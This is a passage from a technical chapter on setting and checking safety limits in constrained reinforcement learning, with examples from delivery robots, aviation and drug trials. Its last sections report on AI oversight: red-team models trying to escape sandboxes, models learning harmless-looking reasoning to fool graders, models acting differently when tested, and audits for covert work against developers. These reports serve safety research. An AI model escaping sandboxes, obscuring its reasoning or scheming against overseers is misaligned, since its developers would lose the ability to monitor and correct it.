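A constraint can allow too much harm even when the cost function counts the right harm and the risk measure summarises it as the designers intended, because the budget may be too large or may apply to the wrong unit. For example, a 1% chance of harm per second is a much greater risk than a 1% chance per trip or per year.

### Where the budget of 25 came from

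The most familiar budget in safe reinforcement learning is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. It comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks that preceded Safety-Gymnasium. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained three kinds of robot among few or many hazards and used this budget in every case. As in Safety-Gymnasium, every unsafe step counts as 1, whatever the robot has hit or entered.

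Ray and colleagues don't explain in their main text why they chose this threshold. They call it "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people choose before training. They left it out of the benchmark software because they think whoever designs the system should choose it.

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the threshold corresponds to this point. There is no obvious reason for it to be 25 in every task. If a delivery trip lasts ten minutes and has 1,000 steps, 25 steps take 15 seconds, which a robot could spend on a grass verge or on the wrong side of a road. Their own scoring also counts harm below the limit, since if two agents meet the limit and earn the same reward, the one with the lower average cost during training ranks higher.

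The limit of 25 makes more sense as a way to rank algorithms. Under Ray and colleagues' rules, every agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever their rewards. Across 18 tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization earned more than twice the reward of the best Lagrangian method, but it ranked lower because its costs were far over the limit. Such a comparison needs a shared limit to test whether algorithms can bring costs down to a stated level, and many other levels would work as well as 25.

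Researchers still use the limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compares rewards only among the methods that meet it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* uses it both for robots that must avoid hazards and for simulated runners that must stay below a set speed, although these are quite different harms.

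*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) varies the budget with task difficulty, from 5 for running to 20 for reaching a goal and 40 for pressing buttons among obstacles. As a result, one method failed the goal task with an average cost of 27, while another passed the button task with 37.5. This is reasonable for testing algorithms, since a limit that every method meets, or none does, cannot separate good methods from poor ones. But a budget derived from tolerable harm would stay the same across tasks, because a collision is no less harmful when the task is difficult. Under that budget, the harder task might be one that the robot should not do yet.

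### Risk per step and risk per run

If a policy has a 1% chance of a violation at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Over 1,000 steps, a violation is almost certain. To keep the chance of a violation in a 100-step run at 1%, the chance per step has to be about 0.01%.

Without independence, a per-step limit barely constrains the risk per run. Suppose again that the chance of a violation at each of 100 steps is 1%. If all the violations happen in 1% of runs, which are unsafe at every step, the other 99% have no violations. If every run has exactly one violation, at a random step, no run is without a violation. The average number of violations per run is 1 in both cases.

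A per-step limit also allows a different rate of violations when engineers change the length of a step. A robot that acts ten times a second, with a 1% limit per step, is allowed one violation every 10 seconds on average. If an upgrade lets it act 20 times a second, the same limit allows one every 5 seconds. Limits per trip have a similar weakness, because a company that splits one delivery round into ten short trips gets ten times the allowance. Units such as an hour of operation or a kilometre of pavement are harder to redefine.

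### The same limit on many copies

A limit of one serious failure per 10,000 runs allows 100 expected failures over a million runs. Suppose a delivery company tests five robots that each make 40 trips a day. At the limit, they average one serious failure every 50 days. If the company then buys 500 robots and runs the same policy on them, they make 20,000 trips a day and average two serious failures a day, and the policy still satisfies its constraint.

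The full fleet makes 7.3 million trips a year. If the company would accept one serious failure a year, the limit should be one failure per 7.3 million trips, 730 times stricter than before.

The company could object that a larger fleet also delivers more parcels, and that the risk to each customer per delivery has not changed. If the robots replace vans that injure more people, total harm may fall. These are good arguments against a fixed total, but a pedestrian might still ask how much danger all the robots together add to the street. Designers may need one limit on the risk to any individual and another on total harm.

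A chatbot's failure rate can also rise with the number of users. All copies of a language model share the same weights, so a prompt that draws a dangerous answer from one copy will often work on the others. A failure rate of one in 10,000, measured on ordinary prompts, no longer applies once people share such a prompt online.

### Discounted harm

Many training methods discount later harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, harm at step 500 counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the same harm at the start. If a robot acts ten times a second, step 500 comes 50 seconds after the robot starts.

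Ray and colleagues set their limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* defines its constraint on the discounted cost but keeps the value of 25, which can make the limit much looser. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit allows 28 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000 if they all come at the start. But a robot that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 also meets the limit, with a discounted cost of just under 25.

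Conversions between units can go wrong in the same way. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* converts a budget d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ). With d = 25 and γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.025, which matches 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. With γ = 0.99, it would be 0.25, ten times as high. The paper evaluates trained policies against the original limit, so the results would at least show such an error.

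Training can exploit the discount if a policy can postpone harm without postponing reward. For example, a robot that never stops to let its motor cool saves time immediately, and the motor overheats much later. If the harm and the reward come together, as when the robot takes a shortcut across a flower bed, waiting reduces the discounted value of both, so the policy gains little by it.

Discounting is sometimes correct. If each step has a 1% chance of being the last, a discount factor of 0.99 gives exactly the expected cost before the run ends. Discounting also suits repair bills, because money spent next year is worth less than money spent today. Neither reason applies to an injury 50 seconds into a trip with a fixed length of ten minutes. Engineers who need a discount to make training stable can still measure the undiscounted cost of the finished policy.

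### Limits relative to a baseline

Designers can avoid choosing an absolute limit by requiring a system to be no worse than something people already use. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) study relative limits like this in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option by testing options one at a time and using a statistical model to choose the next. The safe version also tries to satisfy a constraint during the search.

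In their main example, researchers run a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. The drug must do at least as well as the standard treatment, within a tolerance ω:

(outcome with the new drug) − (outcome with standard care) + ω ≥ 0.

A patient who receives the new drug does not also receive standard care, so nobody observes what that patient's outcome under standard care would have been. Avery and colleagues estimate it from earlier patients. They use conformal prediction to calculate an upper bound that the true outcome has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding, and compare the new drug with that bound. If an option looks unsafe, the method can fall back on standard care.

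The method provably keeps the share of violations within a rate that the user sets, provided the earlier data represent the new patients or the method reweights the data correctly. The tests used film ratings, synthetic data and a simulator of chemical reactions, not patients. In these tests, the true violation rate stayed below the permitted rate. With a larger tolerance, the method fell back on the standard option less often and found better solutions.

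A limit like this allows as much harm as the baseline causes. If the standard treatment causes severe bleeding in 2% of patients, a new drug that does the same can satisfy the limit. Likewise, a language model that matched the reference model in the RAD experiments would give unsafe responses to almost half of all prompts.

The losses a tolerance allows can also add up over time. Suppose standard care lowers blood pressure by 12 points and the tolerance is 2. A drug that lowers it by 10 points would pass. If that drug becomes the new standard, the next one can pass at 8, and the one after that at 6. Clinical trial statisticians call this biocreep. Comparing every new drug with the original standard prevents it.

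Baselines are still useful when people who reject the new option will keep using the old one. If a new drug has the same 2% risk of bleeding as the old one and only replaces it, it adds no bleeding. But if doctors prescribe it to ten times as many people because it is cheaper or easier to take, more patients will bleed.

Avery and colleagues also warn that controlling the violation rate "alone is not sufficient for most high-risk applications", and give medicine as an example. In a trial of 1,000 patients, a permitted rate of 1% lets ten do worse than the tolerance allows. Like any chance constraint, it does not limit how much worse they do. All ten might also have the same kidney disease, and the drug could then be dangerous for everyone with it. Avery and colleagues suggest their approach could extend to other kinds of limit, but leave this to future work.

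### Dividing a budget among steps and parts

A designer who has settled on a total risk often has to divide it among the steps of a run or the parts of a system. The usual tool is the union bound. For failures A₁ to Aₙ,

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

If each of 100 parts has at most a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent. According to Wachi and colleagues, some control researchers apply the same inequality to the steps of a run, because a limit on the chance of any violation is hard to handle directly.

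The bound is almost exact when failures are rare and independent (in the example, the true chance would be 0.995%), but it is too strict when failures overlap. Suppose the 100 parts share a power supply and fail only when it does. The chance of any failure is then the same as the chance of one, 0.01%, so the power supply is 100 times as reliable as necessary. With 1,000 parts, it would be 1,000 times as reliable as necessary. Violations at neighbouring steps of a run also often overlap.

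More parts also mean smaller shares, which can leave a method with nothing to work with. In Avery and colleagues' method, each estimate of an unobserved outcome has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances use up part of the permitted violation rate. With a permitted rate of α and a combined chance of error of ε, the rate left for the search is

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

If α is 5% and one estimate has a 1% chance of error, about 4% is left. Avery and colleagues point out that four such estimates leave only 1%. A fifth estimate would leave nothing. To make each estimate less likely to be wrong, researchers would have to raise its upper bound, and the method would then reject more drugs that are good enough.

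Average harm is easier to divide, because averages add up exactly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system for monitoring deployed AI that defines risk as expected harm, splits it among the data, the hardware and the model, and gives each a budget. The paper does not claim that the three are independent, and harm that arises only from a combination of them still has to be counted under one of the three budgets.

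Banerjee and Raju also require each component to stay within its own budget, which is stricter than limiting the total. With budgets of 4, 1 and 5, a system whose components contribute 5, 0 and 1 fails, although its total of 6 is below the combined budget of 10. Separate budgets make it clear who has to fix what, but designers need some way to move unused budget from one component to another.

### How aviation derives a number

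Aviation regulators publish a derivation that runs from past accidents to a limit on a single component. In its guidance on aircraft systems, known as AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains why any failure that could cause a catastrophe on a large aeroplane should have an average probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour:

1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours.
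2. Failures of the aeroplane's systems accounted for about 10% of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together get a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. If an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures of this kind, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. It sets larger budgets for less severe failures, 10⁻⁷ per hour for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. Safety Gym's budget of 25, by contrast, applies equally to a vase and a moving object.

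The target combines a baseline with a division of risk, and it has the weaknesses of both. It starts from the accident rate of older aircraft, so it accepts that rate as tolerable. It also limits harm per hour rather than in total. If aircraft fly 50 million hours a year, the annual budget is five such accidents, and it doubles if traffic doubles. But because the guidance states each assumption, a critic can dispute the 10% or the 100 and calculate how the target would change.

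### Why testing cannot confirm very small limits

A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is far too small to confirm by testing alone. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Confirming the target would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Any change to the design would mean starting the test again.

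Engineers therefore calculate the risk from parts that they can test. Suppose an aeroplane has three separate control channels, each of which fails about once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. A few thousand hours of testing can check one channel's failure rate, but it is a much weaker test of independence. If just 1% of channel failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as ice or a shared design error, the true figure is at least 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the target.

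Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this objection to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that testing would take far too long, and that having separate teams write several versions of a program would not solve the problem, because the versions may fail on the same inputs. Aviation regulators require developers to specify, write and check software more rigorously the more serious the consequences of an error would be, instead of asking for a failure probability for software errors.

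This is harder to apply to a learned policy, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a specification that an inspector could compare with the code. Adding copies of the policy does not help either, because if one neural network misses a pedestrian, identical networks that receive the same camera image will miss the pedestrian too.

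## Choosing and checking a safety limit

Even if inspectors confirm that a program matches its specification exactly, the program can still contribute to an accident. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the airliner's system allowed them to deploy only when switches detected weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment.

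The reversers never deployed without weight on the wheels, so the safety rule was satisfied throughout. Its designers had used weight on the wheels as a proxy for being on the ground, but for a few seconds the aircraft was on the ground without that weight on its wheels.

### From losses to a written limit

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to anticipate accidents like this. Older methods mostly look for parts that could fail, while STPA also looks for harm that could occur when every part works as specified.

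Another of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, and the false signals caused it to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This is only the most likely explanation, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

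In lecture notes, Thomas (2018) claims that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The handbook supports this with cases rather than a count, which shows that such accidents happen but not how common they are. It also reports that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the method's developers.

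STPA begins with losses, meaning anything the people affected by a system consider unacceptable to lose. Suppose the delivery company asks everyone who uses the pavement. Pedestrians mention injuries, shopkeepers mention broken goods, and wheelchair users mention being unable to get past. Their answers determine which harms the cost function has to cover. They also help the company choose a risk measure, because a limit on the mean may suit broken goods but not injuries.

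The analysts then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. The designers must be able to control it, and its description should not contain the word "unsafe", which would only restate the question. "The robot leaves less than 1.2 metres of pavement clear" qualifies as a hazard, but "A wheelchair user goes into the road" does not, because the company does not control wheelchair users.

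The company uses this hazard to define a cost function that assigns 1 to every second in which the clear width is below 1.2 metres, whether or not a wheelchair is nearby. Pavements are blocked far more often than people are forced into the road, so the company can also learn from blockages that did no harm.

Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the robot must leave at least 1.2 metres clear. Taken literally, this is a worst-case limit with a budget of zero, and it would keep the robot off every narrow pavement. STPA also allows constraints on what the robot does after a hazard has occurred. For example, if the robot is blocking a narrow pavement and someone approaches, it must move into the nearest gap.

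In the remaining steps, the analysts determine what the robot has to observe. They draw the system as a set of control loops, list the actions that could cause a hazard, and ask why each might occur. The robot might stop beside a parked bicycle because its map gives the full width of the pavement, not the width left beside the bicycle. The cost function therefore needs a measurement of the clear width, which neither a map nor a bump sensor provides.

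The result depends on whom the company asks. If it asks only customers and shopkeepers, it can analyze their answers correctly and still leave out wheelchair users.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing is faulty. It is a companion to ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, which assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and deals with departures from it.

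ISO 21448 covers "insufficiency of specification", which is close to misspecification as defined here. One example is adaptive cruise control with an incomplete rule for the distance to the vehicle in front. The weakness causes harm only under a triggering condition, such as a crash that stops the vehicle ahead almost instantly. ISO treats technical limitations, such as a sensor with too short a range, as a separate category. A better sensor would not correct a rule that lets the car drive too close.

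The standard also lets designers state the budget as an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. They then choose a validation target, which is a test result that would support the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion. If the delivery company accepts one person forced into the road per 100,000 trips, its target could be 300,000 trips without such an incident, which would support the claim with 95% confidence.

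ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Statistics can therefore help set a safety limit, but someone still has to judge how much harm is tolerable.

ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and to keep monitoring vehicles in use. However, it excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Chatbot developers could not exclude these, because many of a chatbot's most harmful answers go to people who are trying to get them.

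### Designing for more than one possible cost

Even a good hazard analysis can leave designers unsure how much weight to give each harm. If two cost functions are plausible, they can keep both and require the policy to meet the limit under each:

maximise E[R], subject to ρ(C₁) ≤ d and ρ(C₂) ≤ d.

The policy respects the intended limit if either cost function is correct. If the true cost is a weighted average of the two, the policy still respects the limit when ρ is the mean or CVaR, but it may not when ρ is VaR. This is because two costs that each have a 95% VaR of 0 can have a higher VaR when combined, as in the example of two robots with rare collisions.

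This protection reduces the reward in the park and street example, where x hours in the park and y hours on the street earn √x + √y. The company believes that harm is x + 2y, so under a limit of 12 it sends the robots to the park for 8 hours and the street for 2. But if children playing in the park make the true harm 2x + y, this schedule causes a harm of 18. The best schedule that keeps both formulas within the limit is 4 hours in each place, which lowers the reward from about 4.24 to 4.

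Limiting the average of the two formulas gives weaker protection. That limit, 1.5(x + y) ≤ 12, allows 8 hours in the park and none on the street, which causes a harm of 16 if the second formula is correct.

If the company trusts the form of its formula but not the exact numbers, it can use the error bound as a safety margin. Suppose the harm per hour in either place could be up to 0.5 higher than the formula gives. The error could then reach 5 over the maximum of 10 hours a day, so the company could lower the budget from 12 to 7. Or it could add 0.5 to each hourly figure, so that the margin depends on the hours the robots actually work.

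| Limit used in planning | Park hours | Street hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula: x + 2y ≤ 12 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Both formulas: x + 2y ≤ 12 and 2x + y ≤ 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Margin on each hour: 1.5x + 2.5y ≤ 12 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.58 |
| Margin on the budget: x + 2y ≤ 7 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3.24 |

Satisfying both formulas reduces the reward by 6%, using the hourly margin reduces it by 16%, and using the margin on the budget reduces it by 24%. The margin on the budget reduces it most because it allows for 10 hours of error, although the robots work for less than 6 hours with that margin.

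Sometimes no policy meets the stricter requirements. Adding the two candidate limits gives x + y ≤ 8, so if a contract requires 9 hours of work a day, no policy is feasible. If the error could be 1.2 per hour, the margin would use up all 12 units of the budget. The company would then have to find out more about the harm, change the service or openly accept a higher limit.

More candidates also cause more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot's response must pass ten cost models, each of which independently flags 2% of harmless responses. Together they would block about 18% of harmless responses.

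These methods protect only against the errors that designers have allowed for. None of the formulas in the table includes wheelchair users, and ten cost models trained on the same labels will probably omit the same harms. A margin also has to cover the error for the policy that training selects. In Thind and colleagues' simulations, margins sized on random designs often failed to do this.

### Measuring harm separately

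A constraint, with or without a margin, reflects a belief about which behaviour is harmful. Testing that belief requires measuring harm independently of the written cost function. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model used to evaluate policies provides useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and covers the conditions in which that system will operate.

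A safety test on new data can still miss harms if its cost model is flawed. HC-RLHF's held-out prompts reduce the risk of passing by chance, but the cost model used in training also scores the responses, so the test cannot reveal harms that this model fails to detect. RePO's tests added GPT-4o as a second judge.

A second measure of harm helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose a cost model misses 10% of harmful responses. If human reviewers miss 20% for unrelated reasons, they will catch 80% of the harmful responses the cost model missed. A second model trained on the same labels might catch very few of them.

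The delivery company could have people watch videos of randomly chosen trips with a recorded cost of zero. The reviewers should not know the cost function and should answer an open question, such as whether anyone had to change course because of the robot. If 1% of these trips contain such an event, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing only trips with a high recorded cost could not reveal harms that the cost function omits.

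Developers may have to keep training from distorting the measures they use to check a model's safety. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" can reveal that a model is planning something harmful. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model's work. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the graded answer.

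### Searching for harmful policies that comply

Engineers can also test containment directly by looking for a counterexample. They reverse the usual training problem and search for the policy that does the most harm within the written limit:

maximise E[C*] over all policies, subject to ρ(C) ≤ d.

In the park example, the true harm is x + 2y and the written limit is 2 park hours. The search finds that 10 hours on the street would satisfy this limit but cause a harm of 20. The company wants no more than 12, so containment fails.

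Training might never choose such a policy, because it earns less than others that comply, so the search can require a minimum reward. If that minimum is 4, the most harmful schedule it finds has 1 hour in the park and 9 on the street, for a harm of 19. The best schedule under the park limit earns only slightly more, 4.24, so a small change in demand or an imperfect optimiser could plausibly lead to a schedule like this one.

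Searching for counterexamples to a safety limit is easy when the true harm has a formula. Otherwise, the search has to rely on a detailed simulator, human judges or some other separate measure of harm, and it can find only harms that this measure detects. A counterexample proves that the limit is inadequate, but failing to find one is reassuring only if the search was thorough.

Companies already use red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), escape other security boundaries, or communicate with agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. These attacks test whether the restrictions hold. To test whether obeying the restrictions is enough to prevent harm, a company could instead ask a red team to do as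 much damage as possible in a simulated environment while following every rule.

### Comparing the limit with real incidents

After deployment, the company can check whether recorded cost and real incidents rise and fall together. Suppose a software update halves the recorded cost, but reports of injuries and blocked pavements rise from 40 in the month before to 50 in the month after, over the same number of trips. The increase could be chance, but if the update had halved the real harm, the company would expect about 20 reports and would almost never see 50. The likely explanations are that the robots have moved harm to places the cost function does not cover, or that people have become more willing to report it.

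Rare harms usually cause too few incidents for such a comparison, but a few unexpected ones can still disprove an assumption. Leveson and Thomas report that the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected cells to vent about once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Even if the whole fleet had flown 100,000 hours in that time, the chance of two or more failures at the expected rate would have been about one in 20,000.

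The battery failures also exposed a conflict between two protective functions. One was supposed to open valves to clear smoke from the aircraft. The other shut down electrical equipment when a battery malfunctioned, which cut the power to the valves.

Using a model can also reveal harms that no earlier test measured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

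Monitoring may reveal a harm only after people have suffered it. It is still a sensible way to correct a rule about minor damage such as scuffed walls, but the company needs other evidence before deploying a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### When the separate measure becomes a target

An independent measure can lose its independence once people use it to make decisions. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the lowest measured harm, they are optimising for the measure, even though the training algorithm never used it. By Goodhart's law, the measure should then become less reliable.

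Some of this effect is luck. Suppose all 20 versions give harmful responses to 5% of prompts, and the developers test each on 1,000 prompts. The best result will be about 3.7%, although no version is safer than the others. Testing the winner on new prompts will usually bring the estimate back to around 5%. But new prompts will not help if the winner scored well because its harmful responses are a kind the instrument misses.

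Defenders of separate measures can reply that choosing among a few finished versions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training. In the example, even choosing among 1,000 versions would lower the best result only to about 2.8%. Training adjusts a model over many steps, each of which can move it further towards the measure's errors.

This reply is strongest when developers use the measure rarely. If they change the model after every failed test and retest it, they are training against the measure by hand. A faulty model with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting attempts, reserving one instrument for a single final check, and finding out why a model failed before they retest it. They will still occasionally need new instruments. After OpenAI turned its model's failures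 into evaluations and used them to improve the model, a good score on those evaluations was weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often this happens and setting thresholds that would block a model from proceeding.

### Making a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

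For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of one particular town. It would rest on three further claims:

- The trained policy meets its written limits.
- Any policy that meets those limits keeps real harm within the intended limit.
- The conditions in the town match those assumed in the analysis, and the company will notice if they change.

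Test trips can support the claim that the trained policy meets its limits. The claim that those limits are adequate rests on the hazard analysis, the reasons for each cost and budget, the separate measurements of harm and the results of searches for counterexamples. If reviewers are 99.9% sure of the first claim but only 90% sure of the second, they can be at most 90% sure that both are true, however many more trips the company runs.

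A safety case can also encourage people to look only for favourable evidence. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson warns about this bias and argues that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

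### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but acknowledges that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

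*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes how the review would work. After the training team completes its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for gaps in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors receive enough access to check the case, and OpenAI prepares to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate it.

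The dissent addresses the bias that Leveson describes, although its author still works for the company that wants to train the model. How much it helps will depend on what the author questions. Under the guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The author could ask whether the pause would work as intended, and whether acknowledgement is the right condition, since someone can acknowledge an alert without understanding or fixing the problem. Likewise, the monitoring requirement covers known types of misbehaviour, so a company could meet it and still miss a new type.

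In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the proposal a good list of aspirations and a large improvement on current practice, but does not think that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is also wary of its reliance on lists. He thinks an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would change the cost function much as counting blocked pavements as well as injuries would, and give developers earlier warning.

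The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside groups, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers:

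- Training did not encourage such behaviour.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another, since a clean record during internal use is weak evidence if monitors could not have detected an attempt. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

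Regulators or companies also need a limit that determines when a developer must present such evidence. OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI would base these levels on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only measure, a developer could make a model much more capable through better reasoning without reaching the level that requires new safeguards.
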